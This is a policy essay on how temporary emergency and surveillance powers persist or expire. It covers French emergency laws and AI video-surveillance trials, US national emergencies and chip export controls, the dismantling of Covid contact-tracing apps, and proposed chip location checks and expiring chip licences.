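France's state of emergency nearly ended in the summer of 2016. A parliamentary inquiry had concluded that it had some effect at first but that this quickly faded, and on 14 July Hollande announced that he would not seek another extension. That night a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency for six months. The same law restored a police power to copy data from phones and computers found during searches. The Constitutional Council, the court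 that reviews French legislation, had struck down that power in February for lack of safeguards. The new version required a judge's permission to use the copied data.

Two days before the emergency ended on 1 November 2017, President Emmanuel Macron signed a replacement law that put milder versions of the main emergency powers into the ordinary security code. Officials could still restrict a suspect's movements, for example, but they now needed a judge's approval to search a home. The 2017 law was due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament postponed the expiry to 31 July 2021 because of the pandemic. The Assemblée nationale et Sénat's *Loi no 2021-998 du 30 juillet 2021* (2021), signed one day before the new deadline, repealed the expiry clause.

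The powers became narrower as they moved into permanent law, and searches now required a judge's approval. But critics had a point when they called this a permanent emergency, since officials could now use powers derived from the emergency without any declaration of one.

### Algorithms that scan the network

French intelligence services may also run algorithms on the equipment of phone and internet companies. The software scans everyone's connection data for patterns that might reveal a terrorist threat, and officials need further approval to identify the people behind a match. Parliament authorised this in July 2015 as an experiment that would end in December 2018.

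The services took more than two years to start running the first algorithm, in October 2017. That same month, before it had produced any results to judge, parliament moved the end date to 2020. Parliament later added another year because of the pandemic, and the July 2021 law made the technique permanent. That law also let the algorithms scan full web addresses, which can reveal what a person is reading.

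Since then parliament has kept widening the purposes. A 2024 law added foreign interference as a new experiment, according to a parliamentary report reproduced by Theatrum Belli. In June 2025 the Constitutional Council struck down an extension to organised crime, along with the scanning of full addresses. The government put both into a military planning bill in April 2026, according to a report by the law committee of the Sénat, the upper house. Opponents in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, complained that the government was bringing back measures the council had already rejected. The bill became law that August after another ruling by the council, though possibly without all of the proposal. The original experiment on terrorism had lost its end date long before.

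### Cameras for the Olympics

France's newest temporary power comes from a May 2023 law that allowed AI software to analyse live video from street cameras and drones during the 2024 Paris Olympics and at other large events. The software looked for eight kinds of event, such as an abandoned bag, a fire, a surge in a crowd or a person entering a closed area, and alerted a human operator. The law banned facial recognition. The trial could continue until 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Games.

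The Constitutional Council's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023) upheld the trial subject to reservations. One reservation required officials to withdraw permission for a particular use as soon as the reasons for it no longer applied, even if the permission had not yet expired.

The law also created an evaluation committee, chaired by the senior administrative judge Christian Vigouroux, which reported around the turn of 2025. It found the software fairly good at spotting people in closed areas and vehicles going the wrong way. Results for crowd density were uneven, and the software did badly at detecting fires, falls and abandoned bags. Of 270 alerts about abandoned objects at the national railway, 62 percent were false alarms, and staff considered only 21 alerts useful. The Sénat's review concluded that the results were too limited to justify either keeping the technology or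 dropping it, and identified several reasons to prolong the trial.

The government first tried to prolong the trial through an amendment to a bill on transport security. According to a later legal submission by La Quadrature du Net (2025), a French digital rights group, the Constitutional Council threw this out on 24 April 2025 because the amendment was not connected, even indirectly, to the original bill. The trial had already expired by then, and the power lapsed for almost a year. The council had objected to the choice of bill and not to the surveillance, so ministers only needed to find a more suitable bill.

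The law of 20 March 2026 on the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps revived the trial until 31 December 2027, according to an amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale. The trial would end more than two years before the Games that justified it. Green deputies tabled an amendment to allow the software only from September 2029 to March 2030. The member in charge of the bill replied, in effect, that the technology needed testing well in advance because preparations for 2024 had started too late. He also told the Assemblée nationale's law committee that an experiment should not go on for ever.

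Within months, the government proposed extending the trial again, until the end of 2030, in its "Ripost" bill on public order and everyday security. In *Amendement n°CL268*, Molac (2026) objected that parliament had only just renewed the trial and that its evaluation had been very mixed. The law committee deleted the extension, but the full house restored it in July. The government argued in *Amendement n°907* (Assemblée nationale, 2026) that testing the software more often and in more varied places would produce better evidence for the final evaluation.

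This argument has some merit, because the first trial produced too little data. But a government could make the same argument after every inconclusive trial. The existing deadline was also still 18 months away, so the government could have collected more evidence before asking for more time.

The bill also extended the trial beyond events to places. The text agreed by both houses, published by the Assemblée nationale (2026), covers any building or public place that the interior minister lists as especially exposed to terrorism or serious violence. Permission lasts a month for an event and up to three months for a place facing exceptional circumstances, and officials can renew both. For a place permanently at risk, permission lasts as long as the permit for the cameras, which can be five years under French law. The text keeps the end condition, but a permanent risk by definition never meets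 it.

RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reported that the Constitutional Council upheld most of the Ripost law on 14 August 2026. The video article stayed in the law and is now in force as article 50, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026). The group, which opposes the technology altogether, calls this a strategy of small steps and notes that officials had already used the "Olympic" power for Taylor Swift concerts and football matches. In September the minister had not yet published the list of places, and it was unclear whether the evaluation committee would continue.

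Some cities ran their own tests without waiting for the national law. The municipal police in Toulouse tested video analysis software from the company Orasio in a trial that ended on 1 February 2026, seven weeks before parliament revived the national one. *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique* (Jusquiame, 2026) describes the test's legal position as unclear. It also quotes Orasio's co-founder, who said on television in May 2025 that the company was technically ready to use a photograph to pick out a wanted person walking past a street camera, if the law allowed it.

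## Why do declared emergencies last for decades, and how did chip controls come to rest on them?

In Britain, Canada and France, legislators at least had to vote before a temporary power could continue, but an American president can renew a declared national emergency by publishing a short notice once a year. Congress can overrule him only by passing a law, which he can veto. About 50 such emergencies were in force in 2026, and the oldest dates from 1979.

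For most of the time between 1994 and 2018, American limits on selling advanced chips and computers abroad rested on declared emergencies, because Congress had let its export control law expire. A permanent law now authorizes those limits, but several newer technology measures still depend on declared emergencies.

### The National Emergencies Act, step by step

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to clear away emergencies that nobody had ended. A Senate committee had begun by studying the only one it knew of, declared by President Truman in 1950 during the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) recounts that the committee found three more still in force, including one from the banking crisis of the 1930s and one over a postal strike.

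Under the National Emergencies Act, the president can declare an emergency, a term the Act doesn't define. The president must name the statutes he intends to use, because the emergency powers come from more than a hundred other laws and not from the Act. The emergency ends on its anniversary unless, in the 90 days before, the president sends Congress a notice of renewal and publishes it in the Federal Register. Every six months, each chamber of Congress "shall meet to consider a vote" on whether to end the emergency. Under a savings clause, pending cases and penalties already incurred remain in force after the emergency ends.

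A declared emergency's yearly deadline resembles a sunset clause, except that the president, rather than the legislature, decides whether to renew the emergency. The president also decided whether to renew the NSA's secret programme after 2001.

Emergencies do sometimes end by default. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) finds no sign that any president renewed or terminated the 2009 emergency over swine flu or the 2020 emergency over foreign equipment in the electricity grid, so under the Act both would have ended after a year. But in August 2026 President Trump declared a new emergency over the grid, according to the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). Willrich's *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency* (2026) explains that the order lets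 the energy secretary ban transactions with foreign entities that the government considers a security risk.

Congress has rarely carried out the six-monthly review. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, whose chairman had helped design the Act, considered the emergency over Iran twice in 1980. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of another such discussion until the 2005–2006 session, when a member of the House introduced a resolution to end an emergency. Congress treats the review clause as permitting a vote rather than requiring one, and faces no consequence if it doesn't vote.

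### How the Chadha ruling strengthened the president

Under the original Act, simple majorities in both chambers could end an emergency without the president's signature. The Supreme Court made that impossible in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*. The House of Representatives had voted on its own to cancel the government's decision to let Jagdish Chadha, a former student who had overstayed his visa, remain in the country. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill in both chambers and presenting it to the president.

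Dozens of statutes, including the National Emergencies Act, contained similar shortcuts. In 1985 Congress amended the Act to require a joint resolution to end an emergency, which the president can veto like any bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so 34 of the 100 senators can block the override and keep the emergency in force.

Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the amendment, argued that it changed little because Congress and the president, if they disagreed, would reach "the same point of impasse" under either procedure. That's hard to reconcile with the original Act, under which the majority in Congress would have won.

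By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and only one had become law. That resolution ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, a month before President Biden had planned to end it. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Trump vetoed both resolutions, and Congress failed to override him. Biden ended that emergency on his first day in office, and Trump reinstated it on the first day of his second term.

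The Act gives these resolutions a fast track, with 15 days in committee and a floor vote within three days after that. But each chamber can change its own rules. In March 2025 the House kept the 15-day period from running out for resolutions against Trump's tariff emergencies over Canada and Mexico, by adopting a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days for those resolutions.

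The Senate voted 50 to 46 that autumn to end the Canada emergency, according to the Office of Senator Tim Kaine's *Senate votes to block tariffs on Canada*. The House did not vote until February 2026. It then backed its own resolution, but without the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein In Trump's Canada Tariffs* (2026).

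In November 2026 the legal scholars Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver proposed that emergencies expire after short periods and require congressional approval, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). If an emergency needed approval from both chambers to continue, a simple majority in either could end it, as the House did with section 702. The best-known reform bills since 2019 have proposed something similar but exempted emergencies that rest only on the main sanctions law. Most of the technology measures described below rest on that law, so those bills would not have affected them.

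### About fifty emergencies, mostly for sanctions

The Brennan Center lists 91 declarations between November 1979 and June 2026, and roughly 50 appear to still be in force. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives a slightly lower figure. The total changes from month to month, and a few declarations have no clear record of renewal.

President Carter declared the oldest emergency still in force on 14 November 1979, ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. Iran released the last hostages in January 1981. Trump renewed the emergency on 3 November 2026, shortly before its 47th anniversary. *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), his notice in the Federal Register, explains that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still carrying out the 1981 agreements.

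More than 80 of the 91 declarations relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), usually to impose sanctions. A president who wants to use IEEPA must declare an emergency and renew it for as long as the sanctions last. Ending the emergency is a diplomatic concession, which few presidents want to make just to reduce the number of open emergencies. How long these emergencies have lasted is therefore weak evidence of abuse.

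Goitein (2025) separates the two groups for this reason in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*. She counts only five declarations under the National Emergencies Act before 2019 that did not use IEEPA, and all five followed sudden events such as the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. In her account, the border wall declaration broke this pattern because there had been no sudden crisis at the border.

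### IEEPA and the tariff ruling

IEEPA applies to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad (Congressional Research Service, *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the National Emergencies Act (NEA)*, 2025). Once the president declares an emergency over such a threat, he may investigate, regulate, block or prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. For example, he can freeze a hacker's bank account, ban the purchase of Chinese network equipment or stop the export of a chip. It is much harder to apply the law to a purely domestic matter, such as an American company training a model in its own data centre.

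In February 2025 Trump became the first president to use IEEPA to impose tariffs. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the law does not authorise them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, gives the vote as six to three. The justices distinguished the power to "regulate" imports, which IEEPA gives the president, from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives Congress.

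The ruling ended the use of IEEPA for tariffs, but it didn't end any emergency. Trump signed an order ending the tariffs the same day, but a month later he renewed the trade-deficit emergency that had justified many of them. The president also kept the IEEPA powers that matter most for technology, including the power to ban a transaction outright, so he can still prohibit particular deals in imported chips.

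### Export controls without an export law

The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the Commerce Department require licences for exports of dual-use goods, which are civilian goods with military uses, such as computers and chips. Congress repeatedly let the Act expire. Each time, the president declared an emergency under IEEPA and ordered the licensing rules to continue.

| Emergency declared | Emergency ended | What Congress did about the Act |
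|---|---|---|
| October 1983 | December 1983 | Extended it for a short time |
| March 1984 | July 1985 | Renewed it |
| September 1990 | September 1993 | Renewed it until June 1994 |
| June 1994 | August 1994 | Extended it until 20 August |
| August 1994 | April 2001 | Revived it in November 2000 for nine months |
| August 2001 | Still in force | Replaced most of it in 2018 |

President George W. Bush's order of August 2001 described an extraordinary threat "related to the expiration of" the Act. The immediate cause of the emergency was that Congress had not passed a bill, although IEEPA is meant for dangers from abroad. Still, if the rules had stopped, some dangerous exports would have needed no licence.

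The arrangement kept the licensing system running for about 23 of the 24 years from mid-1994 to August 2018. In February 2015 the Commerce Department imposed licence requirements on four Chinese supercomputing institutions, and Intel could no longer supply the processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer. These requirements were a compute control in the modern sense, and their legal basis was the emergency declared in 2001.

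Relying on emergency powers weakened enforcement. Maximum fines were lower under IEEPA until Congress raised them in 2007, and the department's investigators lost some of their enforcement powers. It also took away the pressure on Congress to pass a new law. The Senate passed a new export control bill by 85 votes to 14 in September 2001, but House committees wanted tighter controls and the bill died. Exporters still had to apply for licences, so neither side had to compromise. The savings clause in section 702 similarly reduced the pressure to legislate in 2026.

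Congress passed a permanent law in August 2018, when growing concern about China's acquisition of American technology brought the two parties together. The Export Control Reform Act was part of the annual defence bill, alongside a law that tightened the screening of foreign investment. It followed nearly 20 years of executive orders (Hogan Lovells, *Congress mandates permanent statutory basis for U.S. export control regime*, 2018). The Act requires the president to control exports of dual-use goods (Congressional Research Service, 2019). Congress had failed to keep renewing the earlier, temporary law, so it gave the new one no expiry date.

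Yet the 2001 emergency survived. Congress left in place three sections of the old Act that impose sanctions, mainly over missiles and chemical and biological weapons, and said the president should carry them out under IEEPA. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2025) gives this as the reason the emergency "must continue in effect". Trump renewed the emergency again in August 2026, according to a catalogue entry for the House of Representatives' *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2026). Congress could end it by moving those three sections into the 2018 Act.

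### From hackers' bank accounts to cloud computing

President Obama declared an emergency over cyberattacks on 1 April 2015 so that the Treasury could freeze the property of foreign hackers. He and later presidents built on it without declaring a new one. Obama extended it to election interference in December 2016. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, Trump used it to order a rule on cloud computing. Trump renewed the emergency on 24 March 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026).

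The cloud rule would require American providers to check the identity of foreign customers, because hackers often rent servers under false names. The rule also matters for AI because a company that can't buy restricted chips may be able to rent them over the internet, and export licences for hardware don't easily cover renting. Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a duty for providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

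In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule covering both the identity checks and the reporting duty, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office a year later. Trump then revoked the 2023 order, which removed the basis for the reporting duty. The Brennan Center lists that order as revoked but not the 2021 order, so the department could still adopt the identity checks without new legislation.

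Trump declared a second technology emergency on 15 May 2019, saying that foreign adversaries could exploit weaknesses in American communications networks. The declaration lets the Commerce Department block purchases of foreign technology. Trump used it in 2020 to try to ban the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat, but judges blocked the bans, in TikTok's case partly because IEEPA protects the exchange of information. Under Biden, the department used it to ban the sale of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software and to restrict Chinese technology in connected cars. The Federal Register's *Notice of May 11, 2026* (2026) continued the emergency for another year.

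Biden declared a third emergency in August 2023, over investment in sensitive technologies in "countries of concern", chiefly China. Under it, the government restricts American investment in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum computing and some kinds of AI. Congress wrote similar limits into the annual defence law in December 2025, but Trump still continued the emergency in the Federal Register's *Notice of August 3, 2026* (2026). The statute and the emergency therefore overlap, much as they do for export controls.

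### The Defense Production Act and large training runs

The main part of Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that doesn't require a declared emergency. It lets the president put government orders ahead of others, pay companies to expand production and demand information about the industrial base. Biden used the last of these powers to make companies tell the government about any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which was more than any known model had used at the time. The threshold was 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report the results of safety tests and how they protected the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Owners of very large computing clusters had to disclose the clusters' locations and computing power.

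Critics objected that Congress had designed the law for military supply, not for supervising software research. Supporters replied that the power to collect information is broad and that knowing what industry can build is a normal part of defence planning. No court settled the question. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but never issued a final rule. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending the duty after less than 15 months. He didn't need Congress's approval because his predecessor had imposed the duty by executive order.

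The Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so dozens of times since 1950 but let it lapse in October 1990, during the build-up to the Gulf War, and the Pentagon had to rely on older laws to speed up supplies. In 2018 Congress set most of the Act to expire on 30 September 2025. It had evidently extended the Act by April 2026, when Trump signed five decisions on energy supplies under it. Whether a president could revive the reporting duty now depends on how long that extension lasts.

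### Chip exports under the permanent law

The controls on AI chips that began in October 2022 rest on the Export Control Reform Act, so they don't depend on a declared emergency or a yearly notice. Companies need a Commerce Department licence to export chips above a certain performance level, or the machines that make them, to China. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) explains that IEEPA remains one of several laws behind the wider export control system.

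| Measure | Legal basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for AI chip exports | Export Control Reform Act, no expiry date | In force, with terms that officials can change |
| Export control emergency, 2001 | IEEPA, yearly renewal | Renewed August 2026, for older sanctions |
| Cyber emergency, 2015 | IEEPA, yearly renewal | Renewed March 2026 |
| Supply-chain emergency, 2019 | IEEPA, yearly renewal | Renewed May 2026 |
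| Investment emergency, 2023 | IEEPA, yearly renewal | Renewed August 2026 |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Cyber emergency | Proposed in 2024; the 2021 order behind them remains |
| Reports on large training runs | Defense Production Act | Revoked January 2025 |

Chip controls have kept changing even though the law behind them has no end date. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world, and the Trump administration abandoned it in May before companies had to comply. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. By August it had also greatly relaxed the controls on the United Arab Emirates. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) finds it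 unclear what the United States got in return. Officials made all these changes by regulation or licence, and could tighten the rules again in the same way, without a vote in Congress.

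## Can a technology be built to stop by itself?

Most of the measures described so far ended because a legislature, a court or a minister acted, or failed to act in time. The engineers behind Europe's decentralised contact-tracing apps tried to make the technology stop by itself. This worked for the data, which phones automatically deleted after about two weeks, but the software ran until health authorities, Apple and Google switched it off.

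Researchers have since proposed AI chips with licences that expire. Expiry has the opposite effect in this case, because it stops or slows the chip and leaves the control in place.

### How phones limited their own data

Apple and Google announced their contact-tracing system on 10 April 2020. A week earlier, academics from several European universities had published a similar design called DP-3T. *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020) describes three versions of DP-3T, one very close to Apple and Google's system.

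Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020) and the companion *Exposure Notification Bluetooth Specification* (2020) explain how the Apple and Google system worked:

1. Once a day, the phone generates a random key, which has no connection to its owner or to the previous day's key.
2. The phone uses the key to calculate short-lived codes and broadcasts the current one over Bluetooth about four times a second. The code changes roughly every 15 minutes, at the same moment as the phone's Bluetooth address, so a listener cannot link the old code to the new one.
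3. Phones nearby record the codes they receive, along with the time and the signal strength.
4. If the owner tests positive and agrees to report it, the phone uploads its own daily keys for the days when the owner may have been infectious, typically the last 14.
5. Other phones download these keys, recalculate the codes and compare them with the ones they have recorded. If there is a match, and the contact was long and close enough, the phone warns its owner.
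6. The phone deletes keys and recorded codes after about 14 days.

The code for a ten-minute interval *j* is AES(HKDF(daily key), *j*), where AES and HKDF are standard cryptographic functions. Anyone with the daily key can calculate the codes for all 144 intervals of that day. Without the key, the codes look random, and nobody can feasibly work out the key from them. The keys stay on the phone unless its owner reports a positive test.

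The server therefore holds a list of daily keys from people who tested positive, but no record of whom they met. However, once someone's daily key is public, anyone who recorded that person's codes can link them across 24 hours, so Troncoso and colleagues recommended keys that lasted only two to four hours. The specification also forbids servers from keeping information about who uploaded what, but no technical barrier stops the operator from doing so. When a phone issues a warning, it gives the health authority the day of the contact, its length and the signal strength, according to Google's *Exposure Notifications Frequently Asked Questions* (2020).

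### The alternative of a central register

In PEPP-PT, a rival European design, the health authority produced the codes. It gave every user a permanent identifier and encrypted all the identifiers with a secret key that it changed periodically. *SpreadMeNot* (2020), a paper proposing another tracing protocol, points out that anyone with those keys could track every registered user.

Officials have to delete a central register themselves, as in Australia and Norway, and police may be able to obtain it, as in Singapore. Troncoso and colleagues argued that nobody could force the release of contact data from their server because it never held any.

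Keeping so little data had drawbacks. The philosophers Lucie White and Philippe van Basshuysen argued that a central database would have let people report symptoms before a test confirmed the infection, and so warn their contacts sooner. Masel, Petrie and colleagues, who had worked on such apps in several countries, regret in their 2023 retrospective, *Digital contact tracing/notification for SARS-CoV-2*, that the system collected almost no data that scientists could use to study how the virus spread.

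But the decentralised design could still work. AlgorithmWatch's *Digital contact tracing apps* summarises a *Nature* study of the app for England and Wales. The study estimated that the app prevented 284,000 or 594,000 infections by the end of 2020, depending on the method. It was observational, and a German computer scientist objected that its estimate of the share of warned people who were infected was far above the rate measured in Denmark.

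### Did the system dismantle itself?

The DP-3T designers promised what they called graceful dismantling: "The system will dismantle itself after the end of the epidemic." They expected infected people to stop uploading keys and everyone else to stop using the app. The remaining data would then disappear within 14 days.

In Ireland, people stopped uploading keys long before the epidemic was over. AlgorithmWatch reports that Stephen Farrell and Doug Leith of Trinity College Dublin studied the Irish app from October 2020 to April 2021. Only 25 percent of the users they expected to report a positive test uploaded their keys, and only 15 percent did in the later months. A system that fades when people stop reporting can therefore fail while the danger lasts, because people may also not report for other reasons, for example if they lose interest or never receive the code they need.

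After the apps lost their purpose, an iPhone with the feature turned on kept exchanging codes until someone turned it off. In March 2023, 9to5Mac reported that a new version of the iPhone's operating system let health authorities turn the feature off remotely, and that the phone would then stop recording and delete what it had collected. One reader commented that they would leave the feature on until their state deactivated it, since it used only about 2 percent of the battery.

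Most American states shut down their exposure notification systems on 11 May 2023, the day the federal public health emergency expired, according to Powers's article *Successful COVID-19 Exposure Notification System Shuts Down in Most States*, written for the association that ran the national servers. A legal expiry date outside the app's own design therefore helped to end the American system.

Apple and Google had promised to disable the system region by region "when it is no longer needed", but they gave no date and no test for deciding when that was. Google's *Exposure Notifications API service update* says that the programming interface for Android apps closed on 18 September 2023. 9to5Google's *Google has removed Android's COVID-19 exposure notification settings* reports that the company removed the settings from Android phones that autumn.

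Apple took longer. According to iMore's *iOS 18 is the end of an era*, some people testing the next iPhone software in June 2024 found that the settings had gone, though this seemed to depend on where they lived. Apple's developer page *ENExposureInfo* lists part of the interface as available in every version up to iOS 27.0. In October 2026, Apple's main *Exposure Notification* page still linked to a form for requesting permission to use the system. These pages don't prove that the code still works on any phone, but they suggest that restarting the system would not require building it from scratch.

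Of the five aspects of winding down, only the deletion of stored data happened automatically. Once a phone stopped recording, its last codes were gone two weeks later without anyone having to decide to delete them. People with the necessary access had to deliberately end the operation and remove the infrastructure.

Apple and Google had most of that access. Masel and colleagues describe them as gatekeepers, because iPhones could not reliably exchange Bluetooth codes in the background unless Apple allowed it. James Petrie, a co-author, proposed letting users who tested positive after receiving a warning choose to share more data with health officials. Apple rejected the idea as a threat to privacy. The companies' control protected users from function creep by making the limits hard for any government to loosen, but it also left governments and voters with little say in setting them.

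### Chips that report their location

The American government wants to know where exported AI chips end up, because export licences achieve little if smugglers can move the chips afterwards. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China.

A server at a known location can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal can go faster, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. The method can show that a chip is in the right part of the world, but not which building it is in.

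The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location check on advanced chips sent abroad. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 also counts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as a security mechanism, so the check would not have to be electronic (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The Commerce Department would choose among the options and impose the requirement within a year of the bill becoming law. Companies would have to report chips whose location they could not confirm. After a study lasting up to two years, the department could require "enhanced" mechanisms within another two years.

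Rehman, a blogger who supports the PauseAI campaign and claims no legal expertise, thinks this is far too slow and wants some of the inspections to be unannounced. Rehman discusses deadlines for starting controls but none for ending them.

The industry has publicly questioned whether electronic tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says that Nvidia's own staff told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But his account is easier to believe because the company announced at the end of November that foreign cloud firms that rent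 out its chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits.

By early December the bill was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. Congressional leaders had moved in July to add it, along with two other measures against China's chip industry. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval the measures needed to join the defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Leaders had not released the final text as of 4 December, so the tracking requirement could still change.

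A location check does not by itself stop a chip from working. If the Commerce Department lost interest and nobody sent the messages, the monitoring would end but the chip would keep working. The stored data might outlast the monitoring. The committee's version lets the department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants to make this compulsory, partly because the records could later help verify an international treaty on AI. That may be a good use of them, but it is a different purpose from catching smugglers, and Rehman has proposed it before the register exists.

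### Licences that run out

An expiring licence goes further, because the chip needs regular permission to work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares such licences to temporary passwords. Each licence unlocks a set amount of computing. Once that is used up, the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator obtains another licence from the provider.

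*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a more detailed design, called "offline licensing". A regulator issues each licence as a digitally signed message that states how much work the chip may do. The chip checks the signature, counts its work and halts when it has used up the allowance. The design only turns chips on or off and does not control what people use them for. It was meant to be ready within a year, ideally through an update to the firmware (the built-in software) of chips already sold.

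When a phone's daily contact-tracing key expires, part of the monitoring ends and nobody can restore it. A chip licence also expires, but its expiry stops the owner from using the chip and leaves the regulator with the power to grant or refuse the next licence.

The control restricts a chip once its licence expires because it is meant for chips that thieves or smugglers have taken beyond the regulator's reach. If those chips could still run freely, the licence would be useless against thieves and smugglers.

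Letting a chip-licensing law expire could disable the chips it regulates. Suppose that the law has a five-year sunset clause. Legislators decide that the danger has passed and let it lapse, and the office that signs the licences closes. Over the following weeks the chips use up their last allowances and stop, even though the legislators meant to lift the restriction. A surveillance power eventually ends if nobody acts, even if a savings clause delays it, but someone has to take a further step to let the chips run without licences.

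### Who holds the keys, and can the feature be removed?

In the Apple and Google system, every phone made its own keys, so there was no master key to steal or misuse. Chip licensing is like PEPP-PT in that every device depends on a secret held by one organisation. In the 2024 design, the regulator signs licences with a private key. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. The manufacturer signs the firmware so that no one else can replace the regulator's key.

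Power over the chips is therefore divided between the regulator, which can refuse a renewal, and the manufacturer, which can change whose renewals count. A data centre in a third country would depend on both, and both would probably be American. Its owner could lose the use of equipment it had paid for because of a trade dispute or a technical failure at the licensing office. Larger allowances would make such failures less damaging, but they would also let a stolen chip work for longer.

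How easily the licence check could be removed depends on where engineers put it. If it is in the firmware, the manufacturer could issue a new version without it. Every owner would have to install the update, and the manufacturer would have to be willing to write one, possibly years after it had stopped selling that chip. The regulator could instead issue a final licence with an allowance too large to use up. That would lift the limit at once but leave the checking system in place for a later government to use on new chips. If the check relies on circuits in the chip, nobody can take them out, and an update could only stop the chip from using them.

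## What makes an expiry clause hold or fail?

Only legislators, ministers and judges can decide whether a legal power continues, whereas a phone can delete its own records on schedule. Some scholars think an expiry date gives a legislature real leverage, while others think it mainly helps governments pass harsh laws that then stay in force. In the American, European and Israeli cases, powers that ended for good usually did so because officials no longer needed them or because published evidence had shown how little they achieved.

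### Do crises enlarge the state for good?

The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of American government, that the state grows in each crisis and shrinks afterwards, but stays larger than it would have been without the crisis. This pattern became known as the ratchet effect. The theory allows for much of the growth to be reversed, so examples of measures that ended do not refute it.

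France fits the theory well. Its 2017 security law left officials with less power than they had during the state of emergency, but more than before it. Britain's permanent data retention law of 2016 went beyond the emergency law it replaced. The Covid apps left much less behind, mostly code and plans for a restart.

In *Accommodating Emergencies*, Posner and Vermeule (2003) examine the related claim that emergencies permanently weaken civil liberties. They doubt that any mechanism stops a legislature from relaxing a law once the danger has passed. They also question whether people come to prefer the restrictions they live under, and whether it would be bad if some restrictions stayed.

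The cases suggest some reasons why emergency powers persist. Since the Supreme Court's *Chadha* ruling, an American president can veto any attempt by Congress to end an emergency that he declared alone. India and Shanghai kept their Covid apps because the apps were useful for other services. A savings clause lets surveillance continue after its statute lapses, so legislators feel less pressure to settle their dispute over the statute. But these legal and practical obstacles are specific to certain powers, and many powers without them did end. Scandals can also lead to new protections. Singapore and Western Australia restricted police access to check-in data only after the police had used it.

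Even clear evidence that emergency powers persist after crises would not prove that anyone had made a mistake. Vermeule (2008) argues that what matters is whether executives receive more authority in emergencies than rational legislators would give them. South Korea made its tracking power permanent after an epidemic had shown what health officials lacked, and that decision may have been sensible.

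The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The causation may partly run the other way, since a leader who plans to weaken the courts has a motive to declare an emergency.

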